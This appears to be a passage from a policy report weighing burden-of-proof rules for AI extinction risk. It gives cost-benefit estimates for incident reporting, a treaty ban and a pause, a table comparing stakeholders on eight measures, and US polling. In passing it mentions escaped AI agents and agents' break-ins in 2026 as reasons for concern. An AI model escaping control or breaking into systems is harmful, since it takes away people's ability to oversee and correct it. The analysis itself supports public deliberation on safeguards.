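Even if nobody can establish how large the risk is, a government must decide which side needs the stronger evidence. Price argues that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who dismisses a possible catastrophe as too improbable to matter, because false reassurance is a worse mistake than a false alarm.

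Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of justification on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they explain that campaigners use high estimates to justify restrictive policies, so the campaigners have to defend those estimates, including against the charge that they are too high. If someone argued for restrictions from low estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would want equal scrutiny of the reasons why those might be too low. They require less justification when the stakes are lower, so a forecast that helps a government prepare for economic disruption doesn't have to satisfy every reasonable person.

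An example from *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, helps to explain why the two rules lead to different answers. It describes a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. A reader could reasonably answer one in six when asked how confident they are of rolling a star, and four in six when asked how possible it is. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance, like not knowing what is on the die's sides, rather than randomness. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect want governments to act on the lower number, which counts only what people can demonstrate, while Price wants them to take the higher one into account. Most of what determines the risk of extinction by AI is unknown, so the two numbers are far apart.

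Both rules support a cheap measure such as compulsory incident reporting. Price's rule supports it because nobody has shown that an AI disaster is so improbable that reports of escaped agents are useless. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule supports it because a developer loses only the freedom to keep quiet about a failure, and the reports would help even if extinction were impossible. The forecasters' estimates support the same conclusion. If reporting cost $100 million a year until 2100, the total would be about $7.4 billion. Using the earlier figure of $3.4 quadrillion for the loss of every American life, the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12 percent implies an expected loss of about $4.1 trillion. Reporting would therefore pay for itself if it removed about one part in 550 of the risk.

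A treaty that bans more powerful AI for 20 years is a harder case. If it cost the United States $65 trillion and halved the risk, as in the earlier example, the reduction in risk would be worth about $2 trillion on the median sceptic's final forecast and $340 trillion on the worried group's. The benefit would therefore exceed the cost only on the worried group's forecast. The ban fails Narayanan and Kapoor's rule because its supporters can't justify that forecast to the people who would lose from the ban.

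Price's rule does not settle whether to adopt the ban, because a ban could also go disastrously wrong. Countries might go to war over a secret project, or the enforcers might abuse their power. Under the rule, the ban's supporters would have to show that these outcomes are improbable enough to ignore.

Each rule fails if people take it too far. Narayanan and Kapoor note that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. Requiring such evidence would therefore rule out necessary bans as well as foolish ones. One of their readers pointed out that uncertainty also weakens their prediction that restrictions would make extinction more likely. Price's rule has no obvious way to exclude disasters that someone has merely imagined, such as Thorstad's endless Christmas carols.

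A reasonable compromise is to require more proof for measures that are more expensive and harder to reverse. This favours starting with measures such as reporting and testing, which are cheap and help show whether stronger ones are needed.

### Eight measures compared

The plans described in the last two sections overlap more than you would expect from the dispute over extinction. The table compares people who want AI risk treated like the risks from asteroids and pandemics with two of the groups that don't want extinction to shape policy.

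| Measure | People who want equal treatment | Trump administration | Narayanan and Kapoor | Is it worth having if the risk is low? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | For: Anthropic supported the state laws | Has considered a national disclosure standard to replace state rules | For | Yes |
| Independent testing | For: Amodei wants it to be compulsory | For, if voluntary | For more government expertise and protection for outside researchers | Yes |
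| DNA synthesis screening | Would reduce the biological danger that Amodei names | Ordered a revised policy, then missed the deadline | Fits their preference for defences close to the harm | Yes |
| Cyberdefence | For: Amodei would make developers protect their models from theft | For: set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | For | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | For: part of the California law that Anthropic supported | Overriding California's law could remove it | For | Yes |
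| Approval before release | Amodei and Hassabis for; others think it too weak | Against any compulsory licence | Against restricting AI development | Depends on the delay |
| Pacing | For, but they disagree about how much | Against: Bessent said "We can't pause" | Against restricting AI development | Perhaps, if it is short |
| Treaty ban | Scher and colleagues for; Amodei against | Against "any form of robust regulation" | Against restricting AI development | No |

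The DNA screening row is the least certain, because its entries for Amodei and for Narayanan and Kapoor are based on their general aims rather than a stated position. Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree on the other four measures in the top half of the table. The administration also supports some of these measures, but it prefers voluntary promises and national rules. The dispute over whether states may pass their own laws is therefore a bigger practical obstacle to incident reporting than the dispute over extinction.

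People disagree more sharply about the bottom three measures, but their positions do not always follow from their views on extinction. Three American campaign groups concerned with present harms also want companies to prove that their systems are safe. Marcus, who dismisses the idea of human extinction by 2030, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, while Amodei, who fears a catastrophe, rejects a ban.

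A short pause may be justified even if the risk is low. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what the risk would be if states enforced a pause of at least six months. The worried group's median was 9 percent with a pause and about 22 percent without one, and the sceptics' was 0.09 percent against 0.10 percent. Taken literally, the sceptics' difference of 0.01 percentage points is worth about $340 billion to the United States. If a year's delay costs 1 percent of GDP, six months would cost about $155 billion, so the pause would be worthwhile even on the sceptics' figures. But they spent only about ten minutes on each of these forecasts, and a difference that small could easily be noise. A world that can agree on a pause may also be safer for other reasons, so even the worried group's much larger difference doesn't prove that a pause would work.

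Both groups in the same project said that a US law requiring tests before deployment would not change their estimates. They may have thought that such a law would achieve little, or that it would pass only if AI had become more alarming. Either way, both sides' support for testing doesn't show that it would greatly reduce the risk of extinction.

### Public opinion

Polls find broad support for rules, including some that divide the experts. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American technological competitiveness, asked Americans to choose between two policies. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules.

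Support for a pause depends more on the wording. In April 2023, 69 percent of Americans polled by YouGov said they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. When YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities used other wordings that spring, support ranged from 51 to 61 percent.

The closest polling on prohibition is a Future of Life Institute survey from autumn 2025, in which 64 percent of Americans said superhuman AI should either wait until it was proven safe and controllable or never be built. The institute campaigns for that policy, and the figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept the technology once it met that standard.

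All these polls came before Coxon's resignation and the agents' break-ins of 2026, so they may understate current concern. They are stronger evidence that Americans want some caution than that Americans would accept the drawbacks of a long ban. Gallup at least mentioned slower development in its question. Support would probably be lower if a pollster added that a medical treatment might arrive years later, or that China might carry on alone.
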